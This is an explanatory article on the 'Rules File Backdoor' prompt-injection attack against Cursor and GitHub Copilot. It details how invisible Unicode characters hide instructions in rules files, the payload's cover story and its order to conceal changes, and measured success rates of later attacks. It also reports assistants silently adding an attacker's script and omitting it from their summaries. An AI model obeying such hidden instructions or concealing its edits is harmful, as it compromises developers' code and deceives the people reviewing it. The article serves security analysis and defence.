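# The "Rules File Backdoor" attack on Cursor and GitHub Copilot

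## Rules files and invisible text before March 2025

The Rules File Backdoor is an attack on AI coding assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which use a language model to write or edit code. The security company Pillar Security published it in March 2025. An attacker writes instructions in Unicode characters that screens do not normally show, and places them in a configuration file that the assistant loads before it starts work. The developer sees an ordinary file, but the model also receives the hidden instructions and may add malicious code to the project. This is a software supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through code, tools or files they take from others. Before that March, the configuration files were already in wide use, and other researchers had worked out how to hide text from people but not from models.

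### Standing instructions for a coding assistant

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so any project information it needs must be in its context. The context is all the text the model receives for a request, including the user's words, the relevant code and whatever else the assistant adds. A rules file is a text file of standing instructions, mostly in plain English, that the assistant adds to the context automatically. Developers can use it to specify a library or naming style without repeating the instruction in every session.

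Cursor, a code editor built for AI-assisted programming, originally kept its rules in a single free-form file called `.cursorrules`. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor made this a legacy format in February 2025, a month before Pillar's disclosure, but continued to support it. The replacement is a folder, `.cursor/rules`, whose files open with a few lines of metadata that determine when a rule applies: in every session, when the work touches files that match a pattern, when the assistant judges the rule relevant, or only when the developer names it. In its *Rules* documentation, Cursor describes the contents of rules as "system-level instructions" and explains that they go at the start of the model's context.

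Copilot works in much the same way. Its maker, GitHub, also hosts many developers' repositories (a project's stored files and their history). The main rules file is `copilot-instructions.md`, in a folder called `.github`, and more files can cover particular parts of a project. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses these instructions by default as soon as someone saves the file. The chat window does not show the instructions, but a developer can open the file from the list of references attached to a response. This helps only if the editor displays everything in the file. Copilot's code review also uses the instructions by default, so one file can influence both how Copilot writes code and how it checks it. Other assistants have their own rules files, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, and several share a common format called `AGENTS.md`.

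Sun and colleagues, at Leiden University, collected 12,110 `.cursorrules` files from 11,427 public GitHub repositories, nearly all created between April 2024 and September 2025. The format took off in mid-2024. Most of the projects were small. A single person maintained 68.5% of them, and only 3.4% had more than ten contributors. Two thirds of the files never changed after their creation. Of the files whose introduction the researchers could trace, 60.7% arrived in a batch of changes that touched more than ten files, so a reviewer would have had many other changes to check. The search did not cover private company code, and it probably missed some public files because GitHub limits search results.

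Serious projects also used rules files. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) studied a more popular set of 401 repositories that used the newer Cursor format. Organisations owned nearly three quarters of them. General programming guidelines appeared in 89% of these repositories, project descriptions in 85% and coding conventions in 84%. Half contained directives for the model itself, such as an instruction to ask clarifying questions before writing code. Much of this reads like ordinary project documentation. The average length was 463 lines, and about 2% of lines concerned security.

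Developers also copy heavily from existing rules. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of all lines were exact duplicates of other lines in their collection. Some of these will be stock phrases that people wrote independently, but Jiang and Nam also traced individual lines by hand and found some that came from the documentation or rules of a software library the project used, from similar projects, or from community template collections such as awesome-cursorrules. Duplication was higher among the directives aimed at the model. Jiang and Nam suggest that this is because such directives carry over easily from one project to another and are a new kind of text that developers have little practice in writing. Cursor's current documentation encourages copying by referring readers to crowdsourced collections and describing a feature that imports rules from any GitHub repository the user can access.

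### Why a model follows text it should only read

A developer who copies a stranger's rules file lets that stranger write part of the model's context. This creates a risk of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows the attacker instead of the user. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) credits the first demonstration to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues. Graves also cites a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4 agents (assistants that take actions themselves) were vulnerable 24% of the time.

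The weakness arises because a language model receives the user's request, the rules file and the code as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software cuts text. A well-written database program, by contrast, sends its commands and data separately, so a customer name that looks like a command does no damage. Labels in the sequence can mark where each part came from, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. But this training produces only a tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote in August 2024, in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, that prompt injection had no fix. In November 2025, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, Google still listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues in its coding tool Antigravity.

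Rules files are a harder case than web pages. A model should treat a web page as information and ignore any instructions in it, but a rules file consists of instructions that the model is supposed to follow. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still have to work out whether the developer meant to give these particular instructions.

Visible instructions do have one drawback for an attacker, which is that somebody may read them.

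### Characters that screens do not show

Unicode assigns a number, called a code point, to every character in every script. A file stores these numbers, and software displays them by applying any formatting commands and drawing the matching shapes from a font. Some code points have no shape, so they leave no mark on the screen. They can still reach a model, because its software cuts the stored text into tokens directly.

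*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports tests of 235 control and formatting characters, 130 of which left no visible trace in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file, though some may show up in other programs. Three kinds of invisible character matter here, and all have legitimate uses.

Tag characters are a block of code points that match the ASCII letters, digits and punctuation one for one. Unicode originally added them to mark the language of a text, and later reused them inside certain emoji, such as the flag of Scotland. Software that does not recognise them usually does not display them.

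Zero-width characters take up no space. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that one of them, the zero-width non-joiner, keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join. Persian spelling depends on this character. The zero-width joiner shapes letters in Indic scripts and combines several emoji into one. A filter that deleted every zero-width character would therefore damage legitimate text.

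Bidirectional controls are invisible characters that set the direction in which software displays text, which matters when a line mixes English with Hebrew or Arabic. They change the order in which other characters appear but don't hide them. For example, the letters a, b, c appear as c, b, a when placed between a control that starts a right-to-left passage and one that ends it.

Graves uses a harmless instruction, "Reply VIOLET", to show how tag and zero-width characters can carry a message. Adding E0000, in the hexadecimal notation that Unicode uses, to each character's code point converts the instruction to tag characters. The letter R, for example, is number 52, and its invisible equivalent is number E0052. The converted instruction has 12 invisible characters, one for each character of the original, including the space.

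The zero-width version encodes the instruction in binary, using a zero-width space for 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for 1. Each ASCII character uses eight binary digits, so the letter R (01010010) takes eight invisible characters and the full instruction takes 96.

Each tag character corresponds to one letter, so a model that has learned the correspondence can read the text more or less directly. Rehberger guessed in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* that models had seen such characters in their training data. To read zero-width text, by contrast, a model has to notice the pattern, split the characters into groups of eight and convert each group to a letter, or write a short program to do so. Graves's study measured how often models followed the hidden text they received.

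### From Trojan Source to hidden prompts

The first widely noticed attack of this sort on programmers did not involve language models. In 2021, Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* showed how to write source code that looks different to a human reviewer than to a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The attack uses bidirectional control characters, which can change the order in which text appears on the screen. Compilers generally reject stray control characters in the code proper, but they accept nearly anything inside comments and quoted text. An attacker can put these characters there to make a comment look like working code, or working code look like a comment.

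One of Boucher and Anderson's examples is a short Python program that appears to take money out of a bank account. The balance stays at 100 instead of dropping to 50 because the word "return", which appears to be part of a comment, is really a command that ends the function before the subtraction. They built working examples in eight programming languages. They also found that the control characters survive copying and pasting in most browsers and editors, so a developer could introduce the flaw by pasting a snippet from a website.

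"Trojan Source" also tested invisible characters, mostly without success. The attack defined a malicious function whose name differed from a familiar one only by an invisible character. Every compiler tested flagged the character, and all but one gave an error. Compilers enforce a strict grammar that an unexpected character breaks, whereas language models accept any text. This is a large part of why zero-width characters became more useful to attackers once models were reading the files.

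Boucher and Anderson wrote to 19 companies and organisations before publishing. All confirmed receipt and nine eventually committed to a patch, but several reports were quickly dismissed at first, and they noticed that vendors tended to close reports that did not fit a familiar type of flaw. TechTarget reported that some critics objected that people had known for years how to hide code this way. Real abuse seems to have been rare. GitHub searched its public commits from January to mid-October 2021 for suspicious bidirectional controls and found 7,444, most of them innocent, though a few used similar tricks to obscure code.

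On 31 October 2021, GitHub announced in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) that its website would flag any file containing bidirectional characters. It advised developers to open such files in an editor that reveals the characters, and said that users could ignore the warning if their bidirectional text was intentional.

Hidden prompts for language models came a little over two years later. On 11 January 2024, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*, the researcher Riley Goodside posted a demonstration in which harmless-looking pasted text made ChatGPT generate an image. The request for the image was written in invisible tag characters. Within days, Rehberger had released a tool for writing and decoding such text, and pointed out that a model can also produce text that its user cannot see. Rehberger added that hidden instructions weaken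 the usual safeguard of having a person approve what an AI system does, because the person approves only what is visible.

Rehberger then showed that invisible text in the assistant's output could leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant separate from GitHub Copilot. A malicious email told the assistant to search the victim's other messages and hide what it found in a link, using tag characters. If the victim clicked the link, the hidden contents went to the attacker. Microsoft had closed Rehberger's first report, which covered only the hidden characters, as low severity after one day. It opened a case the following month, after Rehberger demonstrated the full attack, and by July 2024 the attack no longer worked. Other companies had also begun filtering invisible characters, though unevenly. Late in 2024, Candid.Technology's *AI chatbots vulnerable to data theft via hidden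 Unicode characters*, citing Ars Technica, reported that the ChatGPT website no longer processed them but that OpenAI's API had accepted them until recently.

None of these defences protected coding assistants from hidden text in rules files. Compiler checks did not apply because rules files are never compiled. GitHub's warning covered only bidirectional controls until May 2025, when GitHub (2025) added one for hidden text in general. The chatbot filters dealt with text that people typed or pasted into a chat, but a coding assistant takes its rules from the project's own files, whoever wrote them. In March 2025, Pillar Security put the hidden prompt in a rules file, a type of file that developers were already copying from one another.

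## What Pillar Security demonstrated in March 2025

Pillar Security published the attack on 18 March 2025 in a blog post, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, by Ziv Karliner, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer. Karliner (2025) writes that the company's researchers found the problem while studying how development teams share AI tool configurations. The post goes through one attack on Cursor step by step and includes a video of the same attack on Copilot.

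### The attack on Cursor and Copilot

The researchers began by writing a rules file for Cursor that looked harmless to a person. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the visible text told the assistant to follow best practices for writing web pages in HTML5. The file also contained a longer set of instructions in invisible characters.

They then put Cursor in agent mode, in which the assistant creates and edits files itself, and asked for a simple HTML page. Cursor added the rules file to the model's context and produced the page with an extra line at the end, a script tag pointing to a site the attacker controlled. Cursor did not mention the script tag in its reply to the developer.

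A script tag makes a visitor's browser download a program from the given address and run it as part of the page. Ordinary websites often load outside scripts, for instance to count visitors. But such a script can read what people type into the page, and whoever controls the address can later replace the script without touching the project. In Pillar's example, any harm would start only when somebody opened the page in a browser.

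Karliner provides a video of "the same attack flow" on Copilot but no written steps. SC Media reports that Copilot, like Cursor, added the script when the researchers asked for an HTML page and did not mention it in its reply.

### What the hidden text told the model

Karliner divides the payload into concealment, a cover story and an order for the AI to keep quiet. Concealment gets the file past human reviewers. Without it, an order to load a script from an unknown source would stand out among the coding advice, and a reviewer could delete it.

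The hidden text described the script as a security measure that company policy required. Without this cover story, the model might refuse to add an unexplained script from an unknown site. Karliner calls this "jailbreak storytelling". A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to do what its training would normally lead it to refuse. Rules files suit this technique because real ones contain company policies and the model cannot check with the company.

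Coding assistants usually summarise their changes, and a summary that listed a new security script would invite questions from the developer. The hidden text therefore told the model to leave the change out, saying it was routine and would recur often. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, reproduces the payload, which also suggested a bland remark about secure coding for the model to make instead.

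Pillar did not report trying the attack with any of these parts removed. Each part has a sensible purpose, but outside scripts are so common that the models might have added this one without any cover story.

### Which invisible characters Pillar used

Karliner names zero-width joiners and bidirectional markers, and SC Media, MITRE and The Hacker News repeat this. That list is probably incomplete at best. Most of the other evidence points to tag characters, the invisible counterparts of the ASCII letters.

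Bidirectional controls only reorder text, so they could not have hidden the instructions alone. GitHub's 2021 warning also covered these controls, yet Karliner reports that the hidden characters stayed invisible when reviewers approved pull requests on GitHub. The warning may not have covered every view. A model would have had to decode zero-width text first, whereas Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* reports that many models treat tag characters as instructions without any help.

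Karliner's two references both concern tag characters. One is an encyclopedia article on that block of Unicode, and the other is Embrace The Red's post about its tag-character tool. GitHub linked to that post and Pillar's when it introduced its warning about hidden text. In Karliner's reference list, the title of the Embrace The Red post has an invisible message in tag characters attached to it, a joke instruction for any model that reads the page to print emoji. The message may have come along when somebody copied the title.

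The hidden part of MITRE's copy of the payload begins with an instruction to decode and obey what follows. A model can follow that instruction only if it can already read it, so the wording is also consistent with an encoding that models read directly.

None of this proves which characters were in the file, and Pillar may have mixed several kinds. The question matters for defence because a filter that looked only for the characters Karliner names would miss a payload written in tag characters.

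### How a poisoned file could spread

A real attacker would have to get the file into other people's projects. Karliner suggests they could post it as a helpful set of rules on a forum or in a public collection such as cursor.directory, add it to a popular repository through a pull request, or include it in a template that developers use for new projects. In a press release the same day, Pillar Security (2025) said the file could also spread through a company's internal collection of rules, where it could affect every project that uses them.

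The press release also claims that the attack requires no special privileges. This is true of posting a file on a forum, but a pull request needs a maintainer's approval, and adding a file to an internal collection requires access to the company. Pillar did examine the approval step. Because GitHub did not show the hidden characters, a maintainer could have read everything on the screen and still accepted a poisoned file. The same weakness affected the review of new rules for public collections kept on GitHub, though Karliner does not report submitting a poisoned file to any of these collections.

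Once the file is in a repository, it can influence every later session in which a team member's assistant loads it. Karliner adds that the instructions often survive forking, which creates a separate copy of the repository. He gives no count, but the claim makes sense because a fork includes the rules file, and deleting the file from the original project does not delete it from the fork. Deleting the file also does not repair code that an assistant has already written.

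### Harms that Pillar inferred

The added script was the only harm that Pillar demonstrated. Karliner argues that the same method could make an assistant choose weak encryption, write login checks with subtle gaps or leave out input validation. A rule that claimed to help with debugging could make it add code that sends passwords, access keys or user data to an attacker. These are reasonable extensions, since the model is able to write all of this code. But Pillar published no tests of them, and a model might recognise some of them as harmful more readily than an outside script.

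Some of these harms might not need invisible characters. Karliner also describes "semantic hijacking", in which subtle wording steers the model towards insecure code. For example, a visible rule that recommended an outdated encryption method could pass for an ordinary preference, and a search for hidden text would not find it.

Sonar, a company that sells software for checking code, later published an example closer to these inferred harms. It used two Cursor rules files that looked alike to a person. The assistant restricted a new endpoint (an address where a web application accepts requests) to administrators when given the clean file, but left out the restriction when given the file containing hidden instructions. A missing check is harder to notice than an extra script, so this version is in some ways more worrying than Pillar's. Like Pillar, Sonar did not report how often the attack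 worked.

Heath Renfrow of the security company Fenix24 went further, telling ReversingLabs that hidden instructions could let attackers move through a company's network or reach the systems that deploy its software. In Pillar's demonstration, the assistant only wrote a web page and ran nothing on the developer's machine.

### How far the evidence goes

Karliner gives no success rate, number of trials or model versions. These omissions matter because a language model can respond differently to the same request, and both Cursor and Copilot let users choose between models. One successful run shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works or whether a newer model would ignore the hidden text.

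The task was also very easy. A request for a simple page gives the model little other material to process, whereas a large project may include many files and several competing rules. It is unclear whether the hidden instructions would have the same influence there. Karliner describes the attack as working across different assistants and as a sign of a "systemic vulnerability". The results from two products give some support for that, especially since the products have different makers, but two is a small sample.

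The news coverage did not fill these gaps. SC Media and ReversingLabs described Pillar's findings, and The Hacker News worked from a report Pillar shared with it. None of them reported a test of its own.

Pillar's claims about stealth need more qualification. Karliner writes that the malicious code leaves "no trace in the chat history or coding logs" that would alert a security team. Even if that is right about the chat, the script tag is ordinary text in the generated file. Anyone who reads the code can see it, especially in a simple page with little other code. The press release goes further, claiming under the heading "Undetectable Infiltration" that the code gets past both human reviewers and automated security scanners. Pillar published no test with either. Yet it also advises looking for unexpected links to outside resources, which assumes that a reviewer can find them.

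Visual Studio Code highlights hidden characters by default, according to GitHub, but MITRE describes the prompt in the rules file as invisible in code editors. A developer's chance of noticing the prompt probably depends on the editor and its settings.

Still, a visible line protects only people who read the code. Karliner points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendations without checking them closely. Kaushik Devireddy of the security company Deepwatch told ReversingLabs that many people who "vibe code", or build software by describing what they want in English, use shared configuration files to get better results. Some of them are not developers, and the assistant's summary may be the only account of the change they read.

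Pillar also had a commercial interest in the finding. It sells AI security software, and the post directs readers to its free scanner for rules files. In November 2026 it announced that Vanta would acquire it. This interest is a reason to separate what Pillar showed from how it described the scale of the danger, though it doesn't make the demonstration false. For example, Karliner cites a 2024 GitHub survey as finding that 97% of enterprise developers "are using" AI coding tools. SC Media describes the same figure as the share of respondents who said they had used generative AI in and outside work. Developers who have used such a tool don't necessarily rely on one every day, and the figure doesn't measure how many load rules files from strangers.

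### How MITRE and the OECD classify the case

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, added the attack to ATLAS on 7 November 2025 as case AML.CS0041. It lists the case as an "exercise", with Pillar as the actor and Cursor and GitHub Copilot as the targets. It lists a malware prototype from June 2025 as an "incident", although the prototype's prompt injection failed against every model that researchers tried. The label therefore seems to depend on whether a real attacker was involved, not on whether the attack succeeded.

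MITRE's entry breaks the attack into nine steps, from placing a malicious script on a public website to harming the users of the finished software. It says the researchers "could have uploaded" the poisoned file to open-source communities, but the next step describes users downloading it as though this had happened, and the last describes developers unknowingly using the compromised assistant. Pillar reported no such victims, so these later steps are best read as hypothetical.

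The OECD's *Invisible 'Rules File Backdoor' Threatens AI Code Assistants* classifies the case differently. The page, part of a monitor that gathers news reports about AI, labels the case an "AI Incident" with direct and realised harm, on the grounds that somebody had demonstrated the attack. It marks this reasoning as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. It also lists real estate among the industries concerned, though the connection is unclear. Pillar's demonstration better fits the monitor's separate category for hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but have not yet done so.

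## How Cursor and GitHub responded

Pillar reported the attack to Cursor and GitHub before publishing it. Both replied that users were responsible for managing the risk, though GitHub changed its website a few weeks later. The timeline in Karliner's post is the only detailed account of the first replies.

### The exchange with Pillar

Pillar contacted Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor answered the next day that it was investigating, and on 6 March it concluded that the risk was the users' responsibility. On 7 March Pillar sent more detail, with a demonstration of what the attack could lead to. Cursor repeated on 8 March that this was not a vulnerability on its side.

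GitHub responded faster than Cursor. Pillar wrote to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. Pillar published six days later. Researchers often give a company about three months to fix a flaw before publishing, but they have less reason to wait when the company has said it sees nothing to fix.

Karliner paraphrases these replies rather than quoting them. SC Media reported the same two positions that month. Cursor appears never to have commented publicly on the report, so its reasons are unknown. GitHub has since published policies that explain its view in much more detail.

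### Whose job it was to catch the hidden text

GitHub made its argument most fully in a 2026 post about its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. It describes a "shared responsibility model" in which users decide which repositories to trust and review their contents before using them. GitHub lists prompt injection through content the user chose to give an AI tool as the user's responsibility. It calls cloning a repository (copying it to one's own machine) "an act of trust".

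This position is partly reasonable. GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and cannot vouch for them all. Developers have long accepted that a stranger's project may contain a malicious build script, which can do more direct harm than a rules file, and they don't usually blame the editor that opened it. They could also inspect the output, and in Pillar's demonstration the added script tag was plainly visible in the finished page.

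Vendors can also point out that nobody knows how to stop prompt injection completely, so a company that treated every successful injection as a bug would have bugs it could not fix. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect filters that look for suspicious instructions to remain fragile as long as models receive trusted and untrusted text in a single stream.

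Developers could not have judged whether to trust the rules file by reading it, because the instructions would not have been visible, even on GitHub's own page for approving pull requests. GitHub made the same point about its coding agent in November 2025, when it explained that a maintainer who gave the agent a task containing invisible instructions "would not have been aware of these invisible directives".

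The lack of a complete fix also doesn't excuse leaving the text hidden, because deleting invisible characters is fairly easy even though making a model ignore every malicious instruction remains an unsolved problem. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Sourcegraph quickly fixed a problem with invisible tag characters in its coding agent, Amp, after a report on 14 June 2025, apparently by cleaning the text before the model received it. According to the same post, OpenAI already removed these characters for its own models, while Claude, Gemini and Grok could read them as instructions.

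GitHub's position was weakest on input, because it ran the page where reviewers approved files they could not fully see. Its point about output was better, at least for an assistant that only suggests code. It holds less well for an agent, which can act without giving the user a suggestion to review. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* acknowledges that a poisoned chat can expose access tokens or run code without the user's explicit consent.

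Cursor makes the editor in which developers open rules files, and it decides what text from those files goes to the model. It could have displayed the hidden characters or removed them, though it had no control over GitHub's review page or the forums where people share rules. In the agent mode that Pillar used, Cursor also wrote the web page itself, so the developer could review the edit only after it was made. Cursor was right that users choose their rules files, but this doesn't explain why its software should pass on text that those users never saw.

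### GitHub's warning of May 2025

On 1 May 2025, seven weeks after replying to Pillar, GitHub began showing a warning on github.com when a file contains hidden Unicode text, not just bidirectional characters. GitHub's announcement linked the change to the risk that hidden characters can make code look one way and be read another, "especially by AI", and referred readers to Pillar's post. By adding the warning, GitHub accepted that users needed help seeing the risk, though it did not say it had been wrong to make them responsible for it.

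GitHub advises anyone who sees the warning to open the file in an editor that reveals the hidden characters, such as Visual Studio Code, and check that they are necessary. It announced no block on accepting or downloading such a file. A reviewer therefore has to notice the warning, open the file in a suitable editor, and know enough about Unicode to distinguish a malicious payload from legitimate hidden characters, such as those in some emoji.

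The warning also appears only on GitHub's website, so developers who copy rules from a forum or clone a repository from the command line do not see it. The announcement refers to a file's contents and does not specify whether the warning also appears on the pull request page, where Pillar had found the problem.

Look-alike letters were another gap, which Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, described that May on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. A contributor named James Fuller had tested the curl team by replacing one ordinary letter in a web address with an identical-looking Unicode character. Neither the reviewers nor the project's automated checks detected it. Stenberg reproduced the trick by replacing a Latin "g" with the Armenian letter co. GitHub's comparison page marked the line as changed, but a person could not see what had changed. Gitea, a rival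 code-hosting system, highlighted the odd character.

When a reader mentioned GitHub's new warning, Stenberg answered that it did not help with this case. The replacement letter is visible, so it isn't hidden text. Stenberg complained of getting almost no response from GitHub, but added an update later the same day saying that GitHub had raised the matter internally as a security issue and was working on a fix.

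A look-alike letter could disguise a script's web address in a rules file or in the code an assistant writes, so that the script seems to come from a familiar site, but it cannot hide a whole paragraph of instructions to a model.

### What GitHub has changed since

GitHub's bounty rules have stayed close to the position it took in its first reply. In May 2026, GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* rated the use of look-alike or non-printable characters to mislead other users as low-risk and ineligible for a reward. GitHub had the same exclusion in January 2025, before Pillar's report.

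In its Copilot rules from November 2026, GitHub says it knows about "invisible" prompt injection through repository files and does not pay for reports that only show a change in Copilot's output. A researcher has to demonstrate a concrete effect, such as access to another repository's data or an action that skips a required confirmation. GitHub sums up its view as "Copilot proposes; you decide." Pillar's demonstration would probably still not qualify, because it showed altered code but no breach of an access control.

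The rules also direct reports about Copilot's chat extension for Visual Studio Code to Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, which owns and maintains the extension. So even on the vendor's side, responsibility for Copilot is divided between GitHub and Microsoft.

Microsoft did patch a hidden-instruction attack with a larger effect, called RoguePilot (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company Orca Security found it in Codespaces, GitHub's online development environments. An attacker could hide instructions in a GitHub issue, a post describing a bug or task, and silently take control of the Copilot agent working in a codespace.

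For agents that run on its own servers, GitHub does more than warn. In the November 2025 post, it said that it displays the files used to build the agent's context and tries to remove invisible text before the agent receives it, which is close to what critics had asked for. But GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's agents, in a version from July 2026, mentions only that the cloud agent filters hidden characters in comments and issue contents. The card does not mention filtering rules files, although it recommends using them with the same agent. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* also lists hidden characters under its measures against prompt injection. It is unclear whether the filter would catch a payload in `copilot-instructions.md`.

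The cloud agent also has a firewall, which by default limits the sites the agent can contact. This could stop a hijacked agent from sending out secrets, but it would not stop Pillar's script tag from working, because the visitor's browser loads that script later, outside the firewall.

Copilot seems to have had less protection on a developer's own machine. For the command-line version, the card lists permission prompts and limits on which folders the agent can reach, but no filter for hidden characters. In February 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reported that instructions written in invisible tag characters still worked in Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model. The instructions were in a skill, a file similar to a rules file that teaches an agent how to do a particular task. The post gives no success rate and notes that results depend heavily on the model, but it shows that at least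 one Copilot setup was passing hidden text to a model almost a year after Pillar's report. Anthropic's Claude Code had just begun to detect and refuse such text, though it was not yet clear whether the change was deliberate.

### Cursor's later fix and its new owner

Cursor has not announced a filter for invisible characters in rules files. It came closest to changing its position when it responded to a different flaw, listed as CVE-2025-61592 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

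The flaw affected versions of Cursor's command-line program up to 1.7. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-61592* (2025), the program automatically loaded a settings file from the user's current project, and those settings could override some of the user's own. An attacker could publish a repository containing a settings file that allowed the agent to run shell commands and a rules file that specified which ones to run. Anyone who used the program inside that repository could end up running the attacker's code.

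JFrog's *Cursor CLI Untrusted Project RCE* (2025) credits the discovery to its researcher Assaf Levkovich and gives a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The record appeared on 3 October 2025 and listed no known exploitation. A patch was available at that point but had not yet reached a full release. The entry at GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, links to Cursor's advisory as confirmation.

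Liu and colleagues describe the automatic loading of rules files as part of this flaw, but according to the official record, the fault was in the settings file. The rules file was one way to deliver the instructions. Cursor therefore did not concede that a poisoned rules file is a vulnerability in itself. It did accept responsibility for harm that began with a user choosing to work in a malicious repository, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that users are responsible for whatever they load. In practice, Cursor seems to apply a standard close to GitHub's, accepting a report when the agent can run commands it should not and declining one when the agent only writes bad code.

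SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, on 14 August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Cursor更名Grok Build* (凤凰网, 2026). Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November but kept the software that runs its agents (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). According to the Chinese report, the company has also rewritten the window for managing agents so that it no longer depends on the internals of Visual Studio Code and can run dozens or hundreds of agents at once. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, calls verification the biggest bottleneck in this way of working. If a policy relies on developers to check the output, they have more to check as the number of agents grows.

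### Safeguards and their gaps

A hosting site can reveal hidden characters to anyone who views a file there, which gives an honest reviewer a chance to reject a poisoned pull request before it reaches the rest of the team. This does not help when nobody views the file on the site, as when an agent clones a repository and reads the rules itself.

Removing invisible characters before they reach the model protects people who never check for them, but some belong in the text, as in Persian words and many emoji. A filter can allow for these by counting the characters. Embrace The Red's scanner gives a high rating to a run of more than ten tag characters. A filter with that threshold would let through the six in the flag of Scotland and catch nearly any useful hidden instruction. When the author scanned two collections of skills, most hits were ordinary emoji, and a few were test cases for security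 scanners.

An assistant can filter the copy of a rules file that it sends to the model more strictly than the files it edits and saves. A misspelled Persian word in the model's copy would probably do little damage, but deleting a character from a saved file could break legitimate text.

An assistant could also ask before using rules from an unfamiliar project. That would stop a file from taking effect just because someone opened a folder, but it would not reveal what the file contains, so the question is most useful after the software has shown or removed any hidden text. The question also has to appear before any of the project's files take effect. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in Claude Code that let a poisoned configuration file run code before the developer saw the trust prompt.

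Asking for approval only once also leaves users exposed to later changes. Check Point Research found that Cursor tied a user's approval of an outside tool to the tool's name and did not check whether its command had changed. An attacker could get a harmless command approved, replace it with a malicious one and regain access each time the victim opened the project. A rules file could also change after its first review. Approval would be safer if it expired whenever the contents changed.

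Karliner's advice, which is mainly for users, is to search existing rules files for invisible characters and odd formatting, and to review new ones as strictly as executable code. Karliner also recommends running tools that detect suspicious patterns and checking generated code for unexpected outside resources, unusual imports and needlessly complex expressions. Teams can automate part of this. After Fuller's test, the curl project added a check that scans every file and rejects any non-ASCII character outside a short approved list, which catches look-alike letters as well as invisible ones. This is practical for curl because its files are nearly all plain ASCII, but a project with Persian or Japanese text would need a much longer list.

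None of these character checks stops a malicious instruction written in plain sight. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks* shows that one visible line in Copilot's instructions file can make it add backdoor code to a Go program. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker can use neutral wording, such as describing a harmful step as necessary for debugging. A reviewer has to judge what such a line would make the assistant do, and a busy reviewer may mistake it for a project convention and approve it. Permission prompts can still stop a dangerous command unless the user has turned on automatic approval, but the last check on code that the assistant only writes is a person reading it.

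## Tests and real attacks since the disclosure

Pillar showed one successful attack on Cursor and one on Copilot but gave no success rate. Two later studies measured success rates, but neither tested hidden instructions in a rules file. One put visible instructions in rules files and counted how often Cursor and Copilot followed them. The other added invisible instructions to ordinary questions and counted how often language models followed them. Attackers have also begun to plant their own rules files.

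### Visible commands in rules files

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe AIShellJack, a program that opens a coding assistant, loads a project with a poisoned rules file, asks the assistant to do routine work and records every command it runs. The researchers took five rules files from awesome-cursorrules, a template collection that developers copy from, and paired each with a popular open-source project. They tried 314 payloads, adapted from a library of scripts that security teams use to check their defences. The payloads covered 70 known attack techniques, such as searching for passwords or creating a new user account.

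All of this text was visible. The researchers removed words such as "adversary" that might alert the model, labeled each payload as a mandatory first step in its heading, and said it was for debugging. The user asked only to refactor the project (tidy its code without changing what it does) according to the rules.

Cursor, in the mode that chooses a model automatically, ran the attacker's commands in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On the one project of the five where the researchers compared models, Cursor ran 83.4% of the payloads in automatic mode, 69.1% with Claude 4 Sonnet and about 75% with Gemini 2.5 Pro (the paper gives two slightly different figures). Copilot ran 52.2% with Claude and 41.1% with Gemini. Both models ran fewer payloads in Copilot than in Cursor, so the software around a model, as well as the model itself, seems to affect how often the attack succeeds,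 though the study doesn't show which part of that software helped.

The researchers turned on automatic approval in both products, so these rates apply to people who let an assistant run commands without asking. They ran each test only once and counted even a partial match with the expected command as a success. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole intended action. On that stricter measure, the top rate would be closer to 75% than 84%.

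A smaller experiment with 20 payloads in Cursor tested how wording affected the attack. Fifteen of the 20 attacks worked with both the heading and the debugging explanation, 17 with the heading alone, and none with the explanation alone. The heading's order to act first therefore seems to have mattered much more than the explanation. This is only indirect evidence about Pillar's payload, which was meant to make the model write a line of code, while these were mostly meant to make it run commands. The wording of the developer's request made little difference. Between 15 and 19 attacks worked with each version, including versions that did not mention the rules file.

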